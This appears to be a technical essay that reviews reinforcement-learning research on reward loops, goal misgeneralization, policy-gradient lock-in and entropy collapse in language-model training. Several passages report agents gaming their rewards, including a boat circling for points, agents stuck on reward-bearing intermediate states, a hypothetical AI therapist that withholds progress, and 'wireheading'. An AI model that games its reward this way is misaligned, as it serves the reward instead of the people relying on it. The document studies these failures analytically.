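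Behzadan and colleagues ran training 20 times in each of three settings. In the baseline, the drug did nothing. In the second setting it gave a reward of 30 and added four cells (k = 1.5, u = 4), and in the third it gave 120 and added eight (k = 6, u = 8). The baseline agents scored significantly higher than those with a working drug, whose scores levelled off early. Behzadan and colleagues take this to show that addictive behaviour can emerge in such agents.

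The experiment does not test their theory, though. They derive a condition that is sufficient for addiction on an n-by-n grid with a snake of starting length L₀:

(k − 1)/γ > n² − L₀

On this grid the right-hand side is 60. The paper claims that the third setting satisfies the condition, but the left-hand side is 5/0.9, or about 5.6. k would have to exceed 55. A further condition requires u to be larger than k, so a single drug fruit would have to add more than 55 cells to the snake on a board with only 60 free. Addiction might still appear below the threshold, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

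The agents' behaviour doesn't look much like addiction either. They ate slightly more drugs than seeds, but the difference was not significant. Behzadan and colleagues suggest that the agents had settled into a mediocre policy that better exploration could fix. The drug also made the game harder, since a snake that grows by four or eight cells at a time soon runs out of room. An agent that ate whatever was nearest would have scored badly too.

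Even a strong preference for the drug in the third setting could have been correct given the discounted reward the agent was trained to maximize. With a discount factor of 0.9, one drug fruit eaten now is worth 120, while an endless supply of seeds, one now and another every five steps, is worth 20/(1 − 0.9⁵), or about 49. The researchers judge the agents by their undiscounted total score, but trained them on an objective that gives most weight to the next few steps.

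Their definition of addiction has a similar problem. It requires the agent to rate taking the drug above leaving it, even though the state that follows the drug is worse. An agent with perfectly accurate estimates could meet this definition whenever the drug's reward outweighs the later loss. A better experiment would have trained the agent, then either made the drug worthless or added a penalty large enough to outweigh its reward, and continued training.

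### Loops that pay

Ordinary rewards can hold an agent without any drug. Suppose a task ends when the agent reaches a goal worth 10, but the agent can also circle nearby and collect a bonus of 1 every four steps. At a discount factor of 0.99, circling forever is worth

1/(1 − 0.99⁴) ≈ 25

An agent one step from the goal can do better by turning away from it, depending on the discount factor. At a discount factor of 0.97, the loop is worth only about 8.7, so an agent next to the goal should finish. But if the goal is ten steps away, its discounted worth is about 7.6, so the agent should circle the loop instead. The same reward function can therefore catch an agent in one part of a map but not in another.

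The simulated bicycle that Dayan mentions is the oldest of the well-known cases. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, trace it to Randløv and Alstrøm (1998). The bicycle could gain reward by riding in circles because it was rewarded for approaching the destination but not penalized for moving away. Potential-based shaping would have added a matching penalty.

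The CoastRunners boat was in much the same position. OpenAI had included the game in an internal racing benchmark, assuming that a high score would reflect finishing the race. The boat's loop in the lagoon scored higher than racing did, though there may have been a better loop elsewhere.

Both cases can be explained without compulsion. OpenAI does not report a devaluation test, such as setting the reward for the three targets to zero. With its weights frozen, the boat would probably have kept circling in such a test, because the screen would have looked the same. An informative test would have required further training, with the rest of the course left open.

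### Treating a means as an end

A small reward for progress can do disproportionate harm. Marklund and colleagues prove this for an example with three states. In the common state, the agent earns nothing and usually waits a long time before leaving. It then enters an intermediate state, where it loses 1. From there it can move to the goal, which gives a large reward and returns it to the common state, or it can follow the worst possible policy, which is to stay and lose 1 at every step.

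Suppose the goal gives 20 and the wait averages 100 steps. A full cycle takes about 102 steps and earns 19, or 0.19 a step. If the designers give the intermediate state a reward of +1 instead of −1 because it leads to the goal, cycling earns 21 in 102 steps, or about 0.21 a step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 1 a step. The agent therefore stays, which earns −1 a step under the true reward, the worst possible result. Any reward for the intermediate state above about 0.2, or 1 per cent of the goal's reward, has the same effect.

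The designers mistakenly gave a state credit for the reward that comes after it, which mixed value into the reward function. With these numbers, a blend of 93 per cent reward and 7 per cent value is enough to trap the agent. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed share of value, however small, gives the worst possible result once the goal's reward is large enough and the wait long enough. The environment must have a goal that the agent cannot revisit often, and a state leading to it where the agent can stay indefinitely but which gives little or no reward of its own.

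Designers can make this mistake without writing any reward by hand. Many systems learn a reward function from people's choices between short clips of behaviour. Someone comparing two clips will tend to favour the one that ends closer to success, but the usual method assumes that the person considered only the reward earned within each clip. Marklund and colleagues show that if people favour clips that end closer to success and each clip is a single step, the reward function learned from enough data is the value function plus a constant.

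Marklund and colleagues give two examples from work by Ibarz and colleagues on Atari games. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. An agent with a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely. In Private Eye, another agent moved left and right under a window where a suspect was hiding instead of jumping up to catch the suspect. Marklund and colleagues think the learned reward function in that game may also have rewarded near misses, which is a different fault.

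They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Therapists often ask these patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. If the learned reward function rewarded each short success, and cured patients stopped coming, the AI could get the most reward by never asking patients to resist for more than a minute.

The theorem assumes an agent that finds the best policy for its reward, so the agent stuck at the intermediate state is not compulsive. Staying there is already the best policy, so more exploration would not make the agent leave. Leaving would become the better choice only if the reward changed.

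### The noisy television and the abandoned corridor

Designers often reward agents for curiosity to keep them from settling too early. A common bonus is the agent's error in predicting what it will see next. In a maze, the agent soon learns to predict the corridors it knows, the bonus for visiting them fades, and it moves on to new ones. A television showing random static defeats this scheme because the agent can never learn to predict the next frame. Researchers who put such screens in simulated mazes found that curious agents could stall in front of them.

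Like Redish's drug, the television produces an error that learning cannot remove. But the training program uses the television's error as a reward, so the agent's value estimate can adjust to it. If the static gives a bonus of 0.5 a step and the discount factor is 0.99, the estimated value of watching rises to 50 and stops there. Watching is then the best policy for the reward the designers chose. Switching the television off would be a simple devaluation test, and an agent that was still learning should leave it.

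A bonus for novelty can also cause an agent to lose track of a promising route. This problem is called detachment, a term from the work on Go-Explore, an algorithm for games in which rewards are rare. Suppose two long corridors lead from a starting room. The agent explores half of the left one, uses up the novelty there, and begins its next attempt in the right one. When it has finished with the right corridor, the first half of the left one is familiar and earns no bonus, so nothing draws the agent back to the unexplored half. The agent has failed to explore, and a few forced visits to the far end of the left corridor would be enough to correct this.

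### Running past the coin

An agent can also pursue something that was never itself rewarded. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a game in which the player starts at the left, gets past enemies and obstacles, and receives a reward of 10 for touching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers tested the agents with the coin in random places, without further training, the agents generally ran past it to the end. They still hit the coin a little more often than they would have if it had been invisible.

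Here the reward function was correct and the agents had learned to earn reward reliably. Their training gave them no reason to tell "reach the coin" from "go right", and going right was apparently easier to learn. Putting the coin in a random place in 2 per cent of the training levels made the agents much more likely to pursue it.

This case is the closest of these to a devaluation test on a deep agent, meaning one whose policy is a large neural network. Moving the coin made the end of the level worthless, and the change was visible on the screen, so the agents had information that the boat would have lacked. They still went to the end, but they had no chance to learn from the result. The success of the 2 per cent mixture suggests that a modest amount of experience would have changed their behaviour.

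Langosco and colleagues also compared their actor-critic agent's behavior with its value estimates. The critic's estimates were much higher near the end wall than elsewhere, almost regardless of whether a coin was in view. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the critic's estimate was highest just in front of it, so an agent guided by the critic would have stopped there. The actor instead ran straight through the wall all 114 times it reached it.

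When an agent leaves the state its own critic rates highest, the mismatch could indicate compulsion. Here it is weak evidence, because neither the actor nor the critic had encountered a permeable wall before, and the actor does not use the critic's ratings to choose moves. The result does show that an actor and a critic can learn different things from the same rewards, which makes the hypothetical agent with the two levers more plausible.

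In another of their games, the cue was a key. The agent collected keys to open chests, and only the chests gave a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed what it was already carrying.

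This looks much like an animal nibbling a lever that signals food. For a proper cue test, the agent would have had to keep training with surplus keys. If it still chased the pictures after thousands of games in which doing so brought no reward, ordinary learning would be a poor explanation.

### Why leaving gets harder

All these predictions about the effects of further training assume that the agent can still learn, but deep networks sometimes lose that ability. Agents that train heavily on their earliest experiences can overfit to them and then learn poorly from better experiences later, a problem researchers call primacy bias. The effect reinforces itself because an agent collects its own data. If it learns early on to stay in a loop, most of what it sees afterwards comes from the loop.

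A network can also become worse at learning anything new after long training, a problem known as loss of plasticity. Some of its units may stop responding to any input, so that later errors no longer change them. Such an agent might keep circling after its targets stopped giving reward, and appear compulsive on every test, only because training had almost stopped changing its weights in useful ways. A tester can check for this by giving the agent an unrelated task. If the agent can't learn that either, the tester can infer little from its persistence about the state it was pursuing.

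## Why does training on reward make a policy stop trying alternatives?

An agent can stop trying alternatives even when its network can still learn as well as before. Under the usual rules for adjusting a policy, the agent learns slowly about actions it rarely takes, and a rare action gives it little evidence that could make that action common again. This can happen even when the agent has only two or three actions to choose from in a single unchanging situation, a task called a bandit problem.

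### Slow learning about rare actions

A softmax policy stores a score θ(a) for every action and turns the scores into probabilities:

π(a) = exp θ(a) / Σ exp θ(b), summed over all actions b

Language models choose their words this way. Policy gradient methods move the scores in whatever direction raises the average reward fastest. For a bandit problem, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the change in each score as

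Δθ(a) = η π(a) (r(a) − r̄)

Here η is the learning rate, r(a) is the action's reward and r̄ is the policy's average reward, so the bracket is the advantage.

Suppose there are two actions whose rewards differ by Δ, and the policy takes the better one with probability p. The better action has an advantage of (1 − p)Δ and the worse one −pΔ. One score therefore rises by ηp(1 − p)Δ and the other falls by the same amount, which widens the gap between them by 2ηp(1 − p)Δ. A small change in that gap moves p by p(1 − p) times as much. Per unit of learning rate, p therefore grows at

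2p²(1 − p)²Δ

The probability p of the better action rises at a rate of 0.125Δ when p = 0.5, where Δ is the reward gap, and at 0.000196Δ when p = 0.01, about 640 times slower. A rare action contributes little to the average reward, so its score hardly moves, and the softmax turns that small movement into an even smaller change in probability. With a reward gap of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the better action needs about 66 steps to climb from 0.1 to 0.5, about 540 from 0.01, and about 5,060 from 0.001.

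The formula is the same if p and 1 − p change places, so if the rewards are swapped, the agent takes as long to lose a preference as it took to gain it. An agent that starts at even odds takes 540 steps to reach a 0.99 probability of choosing the better action. If the experimenter then swaps the two rewards, the agent needs another 540 steps to get back to even odds. An experimenter who stopped 200 steps after the swap would see the agent still choosing the worse action 98 per cent of the time and would mistake slow learning for compulsion.

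With three actions, a mediocre one can delay learning of the best one. Mei and colleagues compare two starting policies for actions that give 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Both take the worst action 94 per cent of the time. The first takes the best action 5 per cent of the time and the second-best 1 per cent, and it quickly finds the best action. The second takes the best action 1 per cent of the time and the second-best 5 per cent, so the second-best action's score initially grows more than four times as fast as the best one's. As this policy moves towards the second-best action, its average reward approaches 0.9, which leaves the best action an advantage of only about 0.1. The best action's score then grows slowly, because its growth depends on that advantage multiplied by the action's small probability. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) call this sensitivity to the starting point the softmax gravity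 well in a second paper, *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax*.

A policy trained with the exact gradient does eventually learn to choose the best action. Mei and colleagues prove that after t steps its expected reward is below the optimum by at most a constant divided by c²t, where c is the lowest probability the policy gives the best action at any time in training. Lowering c from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore makes this bound 100 times larger. In tasks with many states, the guarantee can be nearly useless. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) describes cases in which the method takes exponentially long to make much progress.

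The policy keeps shifting toward the better action instead of settling at a mixture. Suppose the agent chooses equally often between the two levers, which give rewards of 1 and 10. The average reward is 5.5, so the better lever has an advantage of 4.5, even if the agent's value estimates are perfect. That advantage shrinks as the agent chooses the lever more often, but it stays positive until the lever's probability reaches 1. The policy therefore keeps changing even when the estimates are correct, whereas in Redish's model the drug kept the estimates rising by producing an error that learning could not cancel.

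The forum post *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* describes an agent that gets a reward of 10 for eating pizza and 100 for "wireheading", or stimulating its own reward. If the agent already wireheads 99 per cent of the time, its average reward is 99.1, so eating pizza has an advantage of −89.1 and training makes it rarer. The post suggests comparing each reward with the estimate for the action just taken, instead of with the average. Once the estimates are right, that difference is zero, and the updates stop while the agent still takes both actions. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the designers wanted the action with a reward of 100.

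### How a run of bad luck becomes permanent

The exact gradient averages over every action, but a real agent updates only on the actions it tries. Suppose its chance of trying another action at step t falls as 1/(t + 1)². The chance that it repeats the same action for the first three steps is 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16, or 0.625. Over T steps, this chance is (T + 2)/(2(T + 1)), which approaches one half as T grows, so half of such agents never try another action, however long training lasts. If the chance of trying another action falls only as 1/(t + 1), the chance of repeating the same action for T steps is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × ... × T/(T + 1), or 1/(T + 1). This approaches zero, so the agent is certain to try another action eventually.

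In *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) propose a test for whether a learning rule commits to an action too quickly. The test assumes that an agent happens to draw the same action at every step, and measures how fast the total probability of the other actions shrinks. If it shrinks as 1/tᵅ, where t is the number of steps, the exponent α is the rule's committal rate. A rule with a committal rate above 1 for any suboptimal action has a positive probability of missing the best action forever. The ordinary softmax policy gradient passes, with a rate of exactly 1, because its updates slow down as the policy nears certainty.

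The natural policy gradient is a variant that removes the slowdown caused by the softmax. In its sampled form, it divides each update by the probability of the action the agent took. With exact gradients, it approaches the best action exponentially fast. With sampled gradients, the chance of trying anything else also shrinks exponentially while the agent keeps sampling a bad action, so the agent may never try another. Mei and colleagues prove that every rule without outside information about which action is best faces this trade-off. Such a rule can be guaranteed to reach the best action, but no faster than 1/t, or it can converge faster and risk getting stuck.

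Two widely used algorithms, TRPO and PPO, derive from the natural policy gradient. Mei and colleagues think this explains why the same algorithm can do well with one random seed and badly with another, and why it helps to run several copies and keep the best. If each run has a one in five chance of getting stuck, five independent runs will all get stuck about three times in 10,000. The explanation is plausible, but the theorem doesn't cover noisy rewards or the limits PPO puts on each update.

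How easily an agent gets stuck also depends on the baseline, the number that the algorithm subtracts from each reward before it updates. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) studied two levers that give rewards of 1 and 0, with a baseline of −1. Pulling the worthless lever then counts as 0 − (−1), or +1, so the agent becomes more likely to pull it again. If an agent with a learning rate of 1 starts at even odds and pulls the worthless lever first, its chance of pulling the good one falls to 11.9 per cent. Further pulls of the worthless lever reduce that chance to 4.2, 1.5 and 0.6 per cent. Multiplying the chances of pulling the worthless lever at every step gives a 41 per cent probability that this agent never pulls the good one. Chung and colleagues ran 100 agents at each of three smaller learning rates. The share that ended up on the worthless lever rose with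 the learning rate, from 5 to 14 to 22 per cent.

Any baseline between 0 and 1 fixes this case, because pulling the worthless lever then lowers its probability. The amount of random variation (variance) in the updates does not determine whether a baseline works, although researchers had usually chosen baselines to reduce it. For three actions worth 1, 0.7 and 0, Chung and colleagues compared baselines half a point above and half a point below the variance-minimising value, which give the same variance. All 15 runs with the higher baseline found the best action, while some runs with the lower one settled on the action worth 0.7. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that subtracting the policy's own average reward is enough to bring the natural policy gradient to the best action, because it makes the updates less aggressive.

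GRPO, a common algorithm for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), subtracts roughly this average. In RLVR, a program checks a language model's answers and rewards the correct ones. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. A wrong answer therefore loses probability whenever a right one is in the group. If every answer in the group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A solution the model finds once in 1,000 attempts appears in a group of eight about 0.8 per cent of the time.

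*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) reports a run that may have stalled like this. At step 3,600 of training, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 60.8 per cent of the problems in MATH500, a mathematics benchmark. By step 4,000 it solved 0.2 per cent, and it never recovered. Its answers had grown until they hit the length limit. Most updates around that time carried no signal from differences in reward, which suggests that nearly all the answers were failing.

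### Why entropy falls

A short calculation gives the direction in which a single update moves policy entropy. An exact natural policy gradient step raises each score by ηA(a), where A(a) is the advantage. For small η, each probability changes by

Δπ(a) ≈ η π(a) A(a)

The new probabilities still sum to 1, because the advantages average zero under the policy. Entropy is H = −Σ π(a) log π(a). Its change is −Σ Δπ(a) log π(a), plus a term −Σ Δπ(a) that is zero because the changes cancel. Substituting gives

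ΔH ≈ −η Σ π(a) A(a) log π(a) = −η Cov(log π, A)

The sum is a covariance because the average advantage is zero. Entropy falls if the actions the policy already favours tend to be better, and rises if the rare ones are better.

A policy that chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.80 nats. If only the most likely action earns a reward of 1, the advantages are 0.3, −0.7 and −0.7, the covariance is 0.31, and entropy falls by 0.31η. If only the least likely action earns the reward, the advantages are −0.1, −0.1 and 0.9, and entropy rises by 0.15η.

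The rise in entropy is temporary. If the rarest action keeps earning the reward, entropy climbs to about 0.99, when that action's probability reaches 0.37, and then falls towards zero as the action takes over. A fall in entropy can therefore also be a sign of successful learning. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, one method drove entropy close to zero early in training, but the larger of the two models trained with it still solved 71.0 per cent of MATH500, compared with 77.2 per cent for the best method at that size.

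Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the covariance argument to language models in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. In their experiments, the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training, which would explain why entropy kept falling. One would expect a positive covariance in a model that starts out competent, because its frequent answers are right more often than its rare ones.

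### One token at a time

A language model's actions are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every position in an answer has its own probabilities and its own entropy. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, work out what happens at one position when training raises the score of one token by a small amount ε:

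ΔH ≈ −ε p (H + log p)

Rewarding a token with probability p lowers the policy's entropy H if p is above exp(−H) and raises it if p is below. For three tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the threshold is about 0.45, so rewarding either of the rarer tokens raises the entropy.

A GRPO step also lowers the scores of the tokens that the model did not choose. Allowing for this, Wang and colleagues write S for p(H + log p) and obtain

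ΔH ≈ −α (S − S̄)

S̄ is the average of S under the policy, and α combines the learning rate with the advantage. In the example, rewarding the common token now changes entropy by −0.14α, and rewarding the rarest changes it by +0.32α. The model draws the common token seven times as often as the rarest, and with the middle token included, the expected total is exactly zero, so rewarding every token equally would leave entropy unchanged on average, to a first approximation. Entropy falls steadily only if common tokens earn higher advantages than rare ones, or if chance runs build up as they did with the levers.

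Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, argue that collapse is easier to trigger than to reverse because models sample common tokens more often. Frequency alone cannot be the reason, because the rarer updates are larger by just enough to compensate. In a more informative experiment, they trained one model using only updates that should raise entropy and another using only updates that should lower it. The first kept its entropy but learned poorly. The second gained reward quickly at first, then lost entropy fast and explored less. The same updates seem to cause much of the early improvement and much of the loss of exploration.

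Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, tested how well such formulas predict the measured change in entropy from step to step. Across three models, their own token-level estimate had a correlation of about 0.4 with the measured change, while the estimate of Cui and colleagues had a correlation between zero and 0.05. Hao and colleagues attribute the low correlation to the assumption that entropy is uniform across the questions in a batch. The covariance formula still holds at a single position, but an average over thousands of positions can predict the next step poorly. Even a correlation of 0.4 leaves most of the variation unexplained.

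Hao and colleagues also found that entropy collapsed rapidly when they trained models only on correct answers, but stayed high when they trained only on incorrect ones. The levers behaved similarly. If every update is a reward, as with a baseline that is too low, whatever the agent does becomes more likely. If every update is a penalty, the agent keeps moving away from what it has just done.

Clipping can also lower entropy. PPO and GRPO ignore further changes to a token once its probability has moved too far from its value when the model sampled the answer. With a limit of 20 per cent, a token at 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012, while a token at 0.7 can rise to 0.84. Hao and colleagues found that the upper limit mostly affects rare tokens in correct answers, whose reinforcement would have raised entropy. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*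 (2025) isolates the effect of clipping by training a model on random rewards, which contain no information about which answers are good. Entropy still rose or fell depending on the clipping limits.

### What a KL penalty preserves

Developers often add a KL penalty, which discourages the trained policy π from moving away from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model as it was before this training. Training then maximises the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(π‖π_ref), which is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the trained policy's answers. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* argues that maximising reward alone is the wrong objective for language models because it makes their output collapse. With the penalty, the reference policy acts as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it.

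The best policy under this objective has a simple form:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The constant Z makes the probabilities of all answers y sum to 1. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a short proof. Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this for r(y) turns the objective into β log Z − β KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens when π equals π*.

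GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, draw out what this implies by comparing two answers:

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β)

If two answers earn equal rewards, the exponential is 1 and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as before training, whatever the value of β. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 15 per cent of the time and a different correct answer 1 per cent of the time, and the rest of its answers are wrong. With a reward of 1 for correct answers, 0 for wrong ones and a β of 0.01, the wrong answers almost disappear. The two correct answers end up at about 94 and 6 per cent, which is still a ratio of 15 to 1.

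Even a slight difference in reward can greatly change the odds between two answers, because the odds depend on it exponentially. With a β of 0.01, a gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. With a β of 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, the factor exceeds 10⁴³. β therefore sets how much extra reward a rare answer needs to overtake a familiar one. In one of their simulations, a familiar answer earned a reward of 0.75 and a rarer one earned 1.0. According to the formula, the policy should prefer the rarer answer once β falls below 0.132, and in the simulation its preference switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

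*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion, that a KL penalty prevents collapse. It correctly proves that π* gives some probability to every answer the reference policy could produce, but an answer at odds of 22,000 to 1 will hardly ever appear in a group of eight samples. The title of GX-Chen and colleagues' paper overstates the opposite view. For equally rewarded answers, the optimum doesn't create or worsen an imbalance, and in the example above the rare correct answer became six times as common as before.

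Training can narrow a policy more than the optimum requires. In one experiment, researchers trained a language model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. At the optimum, the model would have kept its original ratio of 1s to 2s. Yet across a range of penalties and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one answer. Most, but not all, settled on 1, which the model had favoured from the start. Some of the collapse must therefore have come from how training unfolded, and chance in sampling is an obvious candidate.

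The exact gradient can also separate equal answers when there is no penalty. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the rate at which the odds of two outcomes i and j change:

d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢAᵢ − pⱼAⱼ

If two answers have the same positive advantage, training increases the probability of the more likely one relative to the other. Suppose two correct answers start at 30 and 20 per cent, with wrong answers at 50 per cent. The first correct answer is then 1.5 times as likely as the second. By the time wrong answers have fallen to 1 per cent, it is about 4.8 times as likely, and at 0.1 per cent it is about 13 times as likely.

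Between equally good answers, the odds keep growing but ever more slowly, because the answers' advantage comes entirely from being better than the wrong ones and shrinks as those disappear. Sinha and colleagues therefore overstate this growth when they call it exponential. They also call the collapse inevitable whatever the regularisation, which is not true of a KL penalty, because it changes the objective and pulls the odds back towards the reference ratio. A weak penalty may still take longer to do so than training lasts. In their test on a grid with four equally good regions, GRPO put most of its probability on one region even with an entropy bonus.

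### What the results assume

Most of these results concern tabular policies, which keep a separate score for every action in every situation. A neural network uses the same weights everywhere, so a success on one question can raise or lower the chance of trying a rare method on another. The lock-in theorems assume rewards without noise, and the KL formula describes the best possible policy, which training may never reach. The entropy formulas hold only for small steps. Wang and colleagues point out that learning rates for language models are around one in a million, so the error in any single step is negligible, but errors could add up over thousands of steps.

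None of these mechanisms requires anything like wanting. The agent with two levers consists of two scores and a rule for changing them. It has no cue to respond to, no bodily state that could make a reward more attractive, and no judgement of the alternatives that its choices could contradict. In the runs with random rewards, the policy's entropy changed even though no answer was more worth pursuing than any other. An agent that does want things could still narrow its choices for the same reasons, so entropy collapse is not evidence for or against wanting.

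## How far does entropy fall when language models are trained on reward?

Reinforcement learning can raise or lower a language model's entropy, depending on which answers earn the reward. Entropy usually falls, often to near zero, and most of the fall comes early in training.

The bulk of the measurements come from RLVR, in which the checking program usually gives a correct answer a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and also divides by the spread of the group's rewards, so an answer's advantage is

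A = (r − m)/s

Here r is the answer's reward, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. If two of eight answers are correct, m is 0.25 and s is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, including tokens that made no difference to the result.

Researchers measure entropy by computing it from the model's next-token probabilities at each position in its own answers, then averaging over a batch. The averages are low even before training on reward. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured 0.366 nats for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, equivalent to an even choice among about 1.4 tokens.

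The average is low because most tokens complete a word or formula that earlier tokens have largely determined. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) reports higher entropy at words that steer an argument, such as "first", "because" and "however", and at points where a model checks or corrects its work. Lu's survey of the field, *Entropy Control in LLM-RL* (2025), reports that only about a fifth of tokens have high entropy. An average of 0.1 nats could therefore mean 0.5 nats at one position in five and zero at the rest.

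### Most of the entropy goes in the first steps

Cui and colleagues trained 11 openly available models on mathematics and programming. The models came from four families (Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek-Math) and had between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. By default, the researchers used no KL penalty. On average, 73 per cent of the fall in entropy and 76 per cent of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. By step 800, a third of the way through, the figures were 94 and 93 per cent.

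At the first step of one run, Cui and colleagues calculated how much each token added to the covariance that lowers entropy. The average was 0.003, but the top 0.02 per cent of tokens averaged 5.65 and supplied roughly a third of the net total.

Cui and colleagues also found that accuracy on test problems, R, followed entropy, H, along a simple curve:

R = −a exp(H) + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data. Accuracy reaches its maximum, b − a, when H is zero and exp(H) is 1. Further training of the same kind then gains nothing. For example, if a is 0.3 and b is 0.9, accuracy is about 35 per cent at an entropy of 0.6, 50 per cent at 0.3, and 60 per cent at zero.

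A curve fitted to the first 36 training steps predicted the accuracy of Qwen2.5 models over the next 200 steps, with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. GRPO and two other algorithms produced the same curve on the same model.

These good predictions are weaker evidence for the law than they look. An exponential is nearly straight over this range, and in the example above, a straight line between the two ends would miss the curve by less than two points. Entropy also fell while accuracy rose in all these runs, so plotting one against the other would give a smooth curve whether or not the fall in entropy caused the rise in accuracy.

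### Changing the entropy and watching the accuracy

To test whether accuracy depends on entropy, researchers have to change the entropy by some other means. Jin and colleagues did this while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems. In some runs they updated the model once with each batch of answers, and in others four times. They also varied the clipping limits, which restrict how far an update can move a token's probability. In one run they adjusted an entropy bonus (an extra reward for keeping the policy spread out) to hold entropy near its starting value, and in two others they left out all tokens whose advantages had a particular sign. The table gives accuracy averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, with 64 answers to each question.

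| Run | Final entropy (nats) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.366 | 20.4% |
| One update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% |
| One update per batch, only 616 problems | 0.024 | 45.1% |
| Four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% |
| Four updates, upper clipping limit raised | 0.539 | 44.0% |
| Four updates, entropy held near its start | 0.309 | 45.4% |
| Four updates, no positive advantages | 0.884 | 42.7% |
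| Four updates, no negative advantages | 0.015 | 42.3% |

The final entropies of the trained models differ by a factor of 60, but their accuracies differ by about three percentage points. Fitting the law of Cui and colleagues to the untrained model and the plain run with four updates gives an accuracy ceiling of 46 per cent. The same curve predicts an accuracy of 25 per cent for the run with entropy held near its starting value and 5 per cent for the run with the raised clipping limit, but these runs reached 45 and 44 per cent.

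This doesn't refute the law, because its discoverers claimed it only for runs in which nobody intervenes to control entropy. They also doubted that it was universal, because researchers using other models, or answers from other policies, had seen different patterns. But it does mean that the ceiling applies only to one way of training, and that a model can become much more accurate without using up its entropy.

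Preserving entropy did not help much either. The run that held it near its starting value beat the plain run by 0.4 points on average, though by 2.6 points on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition. Jin and colleagues also found no consistent relationship between entropy and accuracy across benchmarks. Lower entropy went with higher accuracy in programming (a correlation of −0.89) but with lower accuracy in following instructions (+0.63), and the correlation was weak on four of the five mathematics benchmarks (between −0.15 and +0.15).

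There is less evidence from models outside the Qwen family. The curves of Cui and colleagues also fit Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models, and Jin and colleagues report that their findings hold for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The blog post *rlvr entropy collapse* (2025) warns that too much of this research relies on Qwen models, which can improve even when the rewards are random. Some of the rapid early gain in such models may come from existing habits that almost any training of this kind would bring out.

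Lu describes an experiment in which ordinary training removed nearly all the entropy in about 200 steps, while training that included answers from a stronger model kept it high. Lu suspects that collapse is often a symptom of poor data or unstable training, and notes that DeepSeek's published recipe for its V3.2 model does not explicitly control entropy. The table is consistent with this, because controlling entropy changed accuracy little.

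Collapse did make Qwen2.5-Math-7B's confidence a poorer guide to whether its answers were right, which accuracy doesn't measure. Before training, the model generally gave its correct answers higher probabilities than its wrong ones. GRPO raised both and narrowed the gap. The effect was worse in runs that lost more entropy.

### What drives the fall

Reusing each batch of answers for four updates instead of one lowered the final entropy from 0.118 to 0.018. It also increased reward during training, but improved accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks by less than a point.

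Raising the upper clipping limit from 20 to 28 per cent gives the probabilities of rare tokens more room to rise, and entropy in that run ended above its starting value. However, clipping cannot be the root cause of the collapse, because entropy still fell by two-thirds with a single update per batch. In that setting, the model being updated is the same one that wrote the answers, so no probability has moved far enough to reach a limit.

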